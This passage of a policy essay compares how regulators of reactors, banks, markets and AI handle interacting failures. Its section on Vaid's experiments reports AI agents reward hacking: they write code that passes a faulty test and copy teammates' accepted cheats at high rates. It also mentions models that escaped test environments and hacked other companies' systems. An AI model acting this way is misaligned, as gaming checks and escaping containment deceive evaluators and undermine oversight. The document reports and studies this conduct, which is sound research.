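| Monitoring of high-risk systems (EU) | One supplier's product in use | Yes, "where relevant" |
| Evaluation before release (US bills) | One model, before customers connect it to anything | Only if evaluators test it with other systems |
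| Evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI) | Models before release or internal use | Possibly, within one company |
| Liability for unintended actions (SAFE AI) | Harm to third parties | Yes, but only after the harm |
| Incident reports (state laws, SAFE AI) | Past events | Only if someone compares reports from different firms |

Liability rules cover the widest range of harms from interactions, because they do not require a regulator to predict how the harm will happen, but the cause can be hard to trace. Suppose one company's agent posts a wrong instruction, another company's agent follows it, and a customer loses money. The second agent took the harmful action, but the fault began with the first, so a court would have to decide how much each developer owed.

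The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Putting a person between automated steps could loosen coupling, whatever the type of failure. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost immediately.

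An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, the July text of U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. "Materially contribute" leaves room for other causes, but "foreseeable" excludes accidents caused by unforeseen interactions, the kind Perrow worried about most. An AI failure that grounded thousands of flights without injuring anyone or damaging property would not count either.

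Whom the rules cover matters as much. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that a federal draft circulating in June left "most AI deployers outside its direct scope". Deployers are the organisations that put models into use. A supporter quoted by the Office of Congressman Obernolte praised the July bill for covering only developers with substantial research spending, saying this spares smaller firms needless paperwork. That aim is reasonable, but deployers make many of the connections between systems, and a firm can connect an agent to a payment system without a research budget.

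### Vaid's experiments on cheating agents

The best evidence that agents behave differently together than alone is Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. About 80 per cent of these ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

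Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic checker had labelled accepted or rejected. The main results for gpt-5.6-luna were as follows.

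| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The teammate accounts for only part of the difference between 7 and 94 per cent. When lone agents were simply told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, 44 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96 per cent did when one was added. Seeing a cheat and being told the rule for acceptance therefore each had a large effect.

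Suppose an evaluator tests agents singly and finds that 7 per cent cheat. If they act independently, a team of 16 should produce about one cheat on average, and the chance that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69 per cent. If the checker accepts that cheat and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them will copy it at the rate of 94 per cent. An evaluator who knew only the 7 per cent figure would badly underestimate the danger, even though the model is the same in both cases.

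Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

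None of this was a system accident. Nothing was at stake beyond the exercise, and Vaid had chosen problems with a faulty test and, in most experiments, supplied the first cheat. The cheat spread through one easily understood link, imitation, which Vaid had predicted from research on how people follow a group. This resembles contagion between banks more than the confusion at Three Mile Island. A similar cheat could become one of the failures in a system accident if, for example, it disabled a safety check that other software relied on.

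An evaluator does not always need a team of agents to find such behaviour. In many of the experiments, each agent worked separately with a record that Vaid had planted. A government evaluator could do the same, but would first have to think of that kind of influence.

### The case for testing one model at a time

Some dangers come from a single model. Chin classifies the risk that someone uses AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as linear and involving one agent, because it runs directly from a capable model to a malicious user to the harm. An evaluator doesn't need to know which other systems the model will interact with to test whether it gives dangerous help. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs defends the SAFE AI Act by citing models that broke out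 of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Evaluators can also test a single model for that ability.

A regulator can also obtain, test and, if necessary, block a single model. The model has an identifiable developer, and a defect found in one copy is probably present in all of them. Combinations of models lack these advantages. Fifty models can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even without counting differences in their tools and instructions, and often no single company is responsible for the group. Approving aircraft largely part by part has the same practical appeal.

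Vaid's results support testing individual models as well as groups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, so a team's behaviour depends partly on which model its members run. Even with no failures in 84 trials, the true cheating rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The ranking of models may not carry over to other tasks. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

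## Why do regulators confuse the two, and what can they do instead?

Regulators of reactors, airliners, banks and AI models have tended to examine parts one at a time and overlook how they interact. Writers have blamed the way investigators learn from accidents, the agencies' dependence on industry, the assumptions behind financial law and rulemaking procedures. Some regulators have understood the danger but lacked the power to act on it.

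### Repairing the part that failed

The economist John Kay, following Perrow, blames accident inquiries for the confusion. Investigators with months to work can always find components that should not have failed and things people on the spot might have done better. Their recommendations would prevent exactly the same accident, but the next one will combine different faults.

Kay illustrates this with a parcel sent by UPS from Britain to the south of France. Snow blocked the motorway, and the parcel reached Lyon two days later. An inquiry would have blamed the weather forecasters, the traffic authorities and the lorry driver. Few of its recommendations would have been worth their cost, and none would have ruled out another delay. The delivery network was linear and loosely coupled, so the parcel was easy to locate and its lateness did no further harm.

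Kay is unfair to the inquiry into Three Mile Island, which criticized the regulator most harshly and recommended studies of how small faults combine. His description better fits some later responses, such as the software change that L3Harris requested after the 2026 ground stop. Schwarcz (2018), in *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk*, finds a similar pattern in the rules that followed the 2008 crisis, most of which were ad hoc and aimed at individual firms rather than markets. Some were also punitive, which Schwarcz attributes to the instinct to blame someone for harm.

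Repairing the part that failed is sometimes the right response, as with airliners, because thousands of similar aircraft could fail in the same way. It achieves less at a one-of-a-kind plant or in a market that will change within a few years.

### Depending on industry for information

The usual theory of regulatory capture is that officials do favours for an industry in return for private benefits, such as a job later on. Weber describes a softer form, "complexity capture", which affects honest officials too. People can absorb only so much information, so as markets become more complex, regulators fall further short of what they need to know. They rely on the companies they oversee for the missing information, and so come to see the system as those companies do.

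The usual protections against capture, such as bribery laws and waiting periods before an official may join a regulated bank, work by changing officials' incentives, so they don't help when an official has good incentives but misunderstands the market. Weber's examples come from the reforms after 2008. Basel III still left banks and rating agencies to assess many risks. Large banks also had to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly closure. Lawmakers rightly saw that a disorderly failure would spread but doubted that regulators could impose good plans, so they relied on the banks to prepare them.

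Weber's article does not test its argument, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two kinds of capture apart. One clue is whether the officials were as surprised as the industry. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators shared the bankers' belief that banks had spread their risks widely, which fits Weber's account. The evidence on the 737 MAX is mixed. The FAA was poorly informed about MCAS, but there were also signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification staff.

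### Treating a crisis as a market failure

Castellano, in *Don't Call It a Failure*, traces the mistake to a premise of financial law. Officials commonly justify regulation as correcting market failures, meaning departures from the efficient balance that competition is supposed to produce. On this view, a crisis is an anomaly, so lawmakers write a separate rule for each apparent cause. Castellano argues that crises come from the same dealings that make finance useful, and that law adds to the complexity because people adapt to each new rule. The Federal Reserve linked the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank to looser regulation, while the Swiss National Bank linked that of Credit Suisse the same year to complications arising from strict requirements.

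The market-failure premise explains less than Castellano suggests. Economists count harm to third parties as a market failure, so an official who starts from that premise can still ask how one bank's collapse would hurt the others. Aviation regulators also approved aircraft largely part by part, though they were not trying to restore a market to balance.

Even a critic of this habit can easily misclassify a system, as Castellano does. The article lists nuclear power plants and computers as merely complicated, on the grounds that their outputs are proportional to their inputs and that examining their components is enough to understand them. Perrow put nuclear plants in the most dangerous cell of his chart. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had likewise concentrated on components.

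Castellano proposes that governments manage financial crises as they manage natural disasters, by deciding beforehand who is responsible for prevention, preparedness, emergency response and recovery. Such planning is sensible because some crises will come as a surprise. But lenders may take more risks if they expect a rescue, whereas preparing for a storm does not make it stronger.

### Making rules for a system that keeps changing

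People commonly blame disappointing reforms on lawmakers acting hastily after a scandal, regulated firms bending the rules in their own favour, or public pressure fading with memory. In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, Awrey and Judge (2020) find all three explanations incomplete for the reforms after 2008. Expert bodies, not hurried politicians, drafted many of the most disputed rules. Many of the unintended effects threatened banks more than the public, which would be surprising if banks had simply got their way. Fading pressure cannot explain why people doubted the reforms themselves.

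Awrey and Judge add a fourth explanation: the procedures for making rules suit a stable subject that officials already understand. Agencies spend heavily on study and consultation before they adopt a rule, then do too little to find out whether it works. Meanwhile, firms move business to wherever the rules are lightest. They cite the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, who found that 11 of the 12 American financial panics between 1819 and 2008 started among firms that did bank-like business outside the banking rules of the day. By June 2018, firms other than banks were making 64 per cent of the American home loans that government-affiliated bodies turned into securities.

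The requirement to put standard derivatives through a clearing house shows why later checks matter. It made the market more transparent and let firms cancel offsetting debts. It also concentrated risk in the clearing houses and gave banks less reason to monitor one another.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Awrey and Judge treat the continuing disagreement about the reforms as a troubling sign, but people would disagree about successful reforms too, because nobody can observe a crisis that a rule prevented. They also point out that SRISK, a worldwide measure of systemic risk, was higher in 2019 than in 2008. SRISK estimates the total amount of capital that financial firms would lack in a crisis, so part of the rise may reflect the firms' growth. The complaint about neglected rules is sounder, and it applies beyond finance. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX, its guidance still used a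 pilot reaction time from the 1960s.

### Regulators who see the problem

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that the financing of AI investment was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and made stress in one area more likely to spread to others. It also mentioned shared technology providers and the difficulty of controlling groups of AI agents. These officials recognise that finance is complex rather than merely complicated, but they may lack the authority to do much about it. The Bank does not regulate private equity firms or investment funds, so it cannot compel them to take part in its stress tests, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*.

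Other officials have lacked data. Harford reports that in 2011 Andrew Haldane looked forward to a map of the financial network that regulators could use to spot overstressed firms and unexpected interactions, much as engineers monitor an electricity grid. Haldane admitted that regulators were "a million miles away" from having one.

An agency's records can help show whether it was confused or lacked the power to act. Officials can fairly be called confused if their assessments treated connected parts as separate, but not if they recorded the dangerous link and asked for the data or authority to deal with it. Some cases involve neither confusion nor a lack of power. When AWS failed in October 2025, for example, the British Treasury already had the power to designate critical suppliers to banks but had not used it.

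### Separating activities: the British ring-fence

Weber proposes restricting how financial firms connect with one another instead of trying to govern each risky decision. He quotes Perrow's later view that a complex system's components can interact unexpectedly "even when they are not faulty in themselves", which is broader than the definition in *Normal Accidents*.

Britain has tried such a remedy since 2019. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) explains that a banking group with large retail deposits must put its everyday banking for households and small businesses into a separate, "ring-fenced" company. This company cannot do most investment banking or, with some exceptions, lend to other financial institutions. The threshold, originally £25 billion of deposits, is now £35 billion. Five groups have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

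The barrier is meant to work even if nobody predicts how trouble will start. The retail bank should be able to keep taking deposits and making payments whether the investment bank fails because of bad loans, fraud or a faulty trading program. An independent review found in 2022 that ring-fencing had made large retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. But none of the five groups has collapsed since the rules took effect, so nobody knows how well the barrier would hold.

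A growing company that needs a product the retail bank is not allowed to sell has to move to the investment bank or to another lender, and may pay more. The Treasury cites research showing that between 2010 and 2019 retail deposits cost these banks about 0.7 percentage points less than money borrowed in the markets. On a loan of £10 million, that difference could come to £70,000 a year.

Separation can also make banks more alike. Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, researchers at the Bank of England, found in 2020 that ring-fencing led banks to use more of their cheap deposits for mortgages and less for services to large companies. If several big retail banks do this, a fall in house prices will hurt them all at once.

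In May 2026 the government said it would keep the ring-fence but relax it to encourage growth. HM Treasury consulted on the details in July and expects to complete the legislation in 2027. Several of the changes would restore connections that the ring-fence cut.

| Proposed change for the retail bank | Connection it would add |
|---|---|
| An allowance for business that the rules now prohibit, worth up to 10% of its risk-weighted assets for credit risk | To investment funds and other financial firms |
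| Lending to UCITS, a common type of retail investment fund | To funds whose investors may all withdraw at once |
| Exposure to vehicles that turn small-business loans into securities | To loans that other lenders made |
| A wider range of derivatives, some lasting longer | To market prices further into the future |
| More sharing of operations with the rest of its group | To any breakdown in the shared systems |

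The Treasury acknowledges that links within finance are "associated with higher levels of contagion and systemic risk", but it considers the changes compatible with protecting depositors, partly because other safeguards have improved since 2011. FStech's *UK Treasury waters down post-2008 ringfencing regulations* contrasts the plan with a recent warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, about the links between banks and private credit.

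The allowance could finance up to £80 billion of lending, and a 10 per cent limit should keep ordinary losses manageable. But the limit applies to each bank separately, so all five could lend to the same few funds. The Treasury also proposes to average each bank's use of the allowance over 36 months. A bank that used none of it for nine quarters could then devote 40 per cent of its risk-weighted assets to such business for the next three and still average 10 per cent, though other rules would probably stop it from going that far.

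The shared operations could include computer systems, data processing and back-office work, according to Retail Banker International. Duplicating these is expensive, and the regulator argues that other rules now protect the services depositors rely on. But separate accounts and capital would not help customers if one software failure stopped both halves of the group.

### Pausing markets: May 2010 and August 2015

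Harford recounts that in 2005 a sparrow flew into a Dutch exhibition hall where volunteers had set up 4,155,476 dominoes. It knocked one over, but safety gates between the sections limited the damage to 23,000. The builders planned to remove the gates at the last moment, because the gates would stop the dominoes from toppling one another across the whole display. Markets have a similar difficulty because they are useful when buyers and sellers can respond to one another quickly, so exchanges interrupt trading only when prices move unusually fast.

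On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The country's two market regulators investigated this "Flash Crash" and reported jointly that September that an investment company had started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

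High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program's target was tied to volume, so if such trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the target would rise from 900 to 3,600, even with no more genuine buyers.

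The futures exchange then paused trading automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Many share traders' own systems also paused, as they were set to do when prices moved sharply. This protected each firm but removed buyers from the market. Some orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes, so a few shares traded for a cent or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

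The futures exchange disputed how much the large seller had mattered. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The interaction between selling programs and buyers who withdrew helps explain why the market fell so fast, whoever started the fall.

Regulators introduced halts for individual shares within weeks, and in 2013 began replacing them with "limit up–limit down". Under this system, a share could trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band was 5 per cent either way, and wider near the start and end of the day. If the price stayed at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for at least five minutes.

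These halts faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 shares and funds. Most halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, dealers buy the fund and sell the holdings until the two prices meet. That morning, many holdings had not started trading or were halted, so dealers could neither value the funds reliably nor protect themselves by selling the shares.

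Suppose half of a fund's holdings, by value, are not trading, and each could reopen up to 20 per cent higher or lower. The fund's value is then uncertain by up to 10 per cent either way, and a cautious dealer will offer a very low price or none at all. Some funds did fall much further that day than the shares they held, which set off more halts. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that about 19 per cent of exchange-traded products fell by at least 20 per cent, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of company shares.

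Each halt gave traders in one share time to think, but together the halts broke the link that kept fund prices close to the value of the funds' holdings. Exchanges later changed their reopening auctions so that the price limits can widen in stages until buyers and sellers agree on a price.

Stopping the whole market avoids this mismatch because funds and their holdings stop together. American exchanges did so four times in March 2020, each time for 15 minutes after a 7 per cent fall, and trading resumed. China fared worse in January 2016 with a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. Investors who feared being trapped had a reason to sell before the second limit. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. The narrow gap between China's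 two limits may have made matters worse. The American limits are further apart, with the first at 7 per cent and the second at 13 per cent.

Halts also hurt people who need cash immediately. They may have to sell something else, which can spread the selling to a market that was calm.

### Looking for interactions: the Bank of England's exercise

Separation and pauses can work even if nobody knows what is about to go wrong. A regulator can also search for interactions, as engineers do with STPA. An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank would survive a shock, and usually covers one sector. The Bank of England (2024) tried to find out how banks and other financial firms would affect one another, in what it called the first exercise of its kind in the world.

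The Bank chose about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses. They accounted for more than 60 per cent of trading in gilts (British government bonds). The Bank described an imaginary political crisis in which prices moved violently for ten business days and a hedge fund outside the exercise defaulted. Each firm worked out its losses and reported what it would do. The Bank combined the answers and ran a second round that took account of how firms had behaved in the first.

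The shock required firms other than banks to find about £94 billion for margin calls, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A margin call is a demand for cash or other security to cover possible losses on a trade. Many of these firms expected to raise the money through repo, but the banks said they would generally not lend more and might not renew some existing loans.

Reviewing each firm's plan separately could miss this. Suppose three funds each intend to borrow £4 billion from a bank that will lend £5 billion in total. Each plan looks sound alone, but if all three funds try to borrow, they will be £7 billion short and may have to sell assets.

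The exercise also showed how fixing a problem in one market can shift strain to another. Some British pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy gilts partly with borrowed money. In 2022 a fall in gilt prices forced these funds to sell, which pushed prices down further until the Bank of England intervened. Regulators then told the funds to keep larger buffers. In the exercise, these buffers helped the gilt market withstand the shock. But as the buffers shrank, the funds asked pension schemes for money to rebuild them. Some schemes sold company bonds to raise it, and together with other sellers they overwhelmed the few buyers in that market, which the Bank called a "jump to illiquidity".

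The result also shows that buffers, which cost money to hold in normal times, provide less slack than their size suggests if their owners hurry to refill them during a crisis.

The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, while the markets it described kept changing. Firms reported what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they would do in a panic. The Bank could find only interactions involving the markets and firms it had chosen, and it acknowledged that a different shock or different starting positions would have produced different results.

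It still gave regulators something specific to work on. The Bank can now lend directly to some insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds if the gilt market breaks down. Finextra's *Bank of England seeks feedback on measures to boost the resilience* reports that the Bank has also consulted on making gilt repo more robust. Both responses could have side effects. Firms that expect emergency loans may keep less cash, while a fund that has learned not to count on its bank may sell sooner in the next crisis, and if many do, the rush will start earlier.

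A second exercise, on private equity and private credit, began in December 2025. According to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, it has 46 participants, all volunteers, and a final report is due in 2027. Volunteers can reveal a great deal, but firms have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

### Shrinking or abandoning a system

Perrow's last resort was to give up a technology. At the end of *Normal Accidents*, he sorted systems by how much harm a catastrophe could do and how much it would cost to use something else. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, airliners, dams and mines. Chemical plants and airliners are in the same cell of his chart as reactors, so he did not base these recommendations on complexity and coupling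 alone. One can therefore weigh them without accepting that accidents are inevitable.

Abandoning a technology also means relying more on whatever replaces it. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the shutdowns up to then were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution as power stations burned more coal. Cleaner replacements would have made that figure much lower. Perrow's emphasis on catastrophes makes it easy to underrate such harm, which is spread over many years and comes from plants working normally.

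Making a system smaller is less drastic. In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow argued for breaking up large concentrations of dangerous materials, people and economic power. Suppose a company stores 90 tonnes of chlorine at one site, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that it all escapes. If the company divides the chlorine equally among ten sites, each with the same chance of a release, a release somewhere becomes about ten times as likely but a tenth of the size, so the expected loss is still 0.09 tonnes a year. The worst case is much smaller, provided the sites do not share a cause of failure. But the company has to pay for ten sets of equipment and guards, and its additional deliveries put more chlorine on the roads.

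Kay would apply a similar principle to banks. Harford reports that Kay favours "narrow banking", which usually means investing deposits only in very safe assets, and expects it to produce simpler institutions with fewer connections. Deposits would be much safer, but people and companies would still want loans, and lenders outside the narrow banks would have to fund those loans with money raised elsewhere. If those lenders borrowed short-term, as Lehman did, the danger of a run would move to firms of the kind that started 11 of the 12 panics in Rockoff's count.
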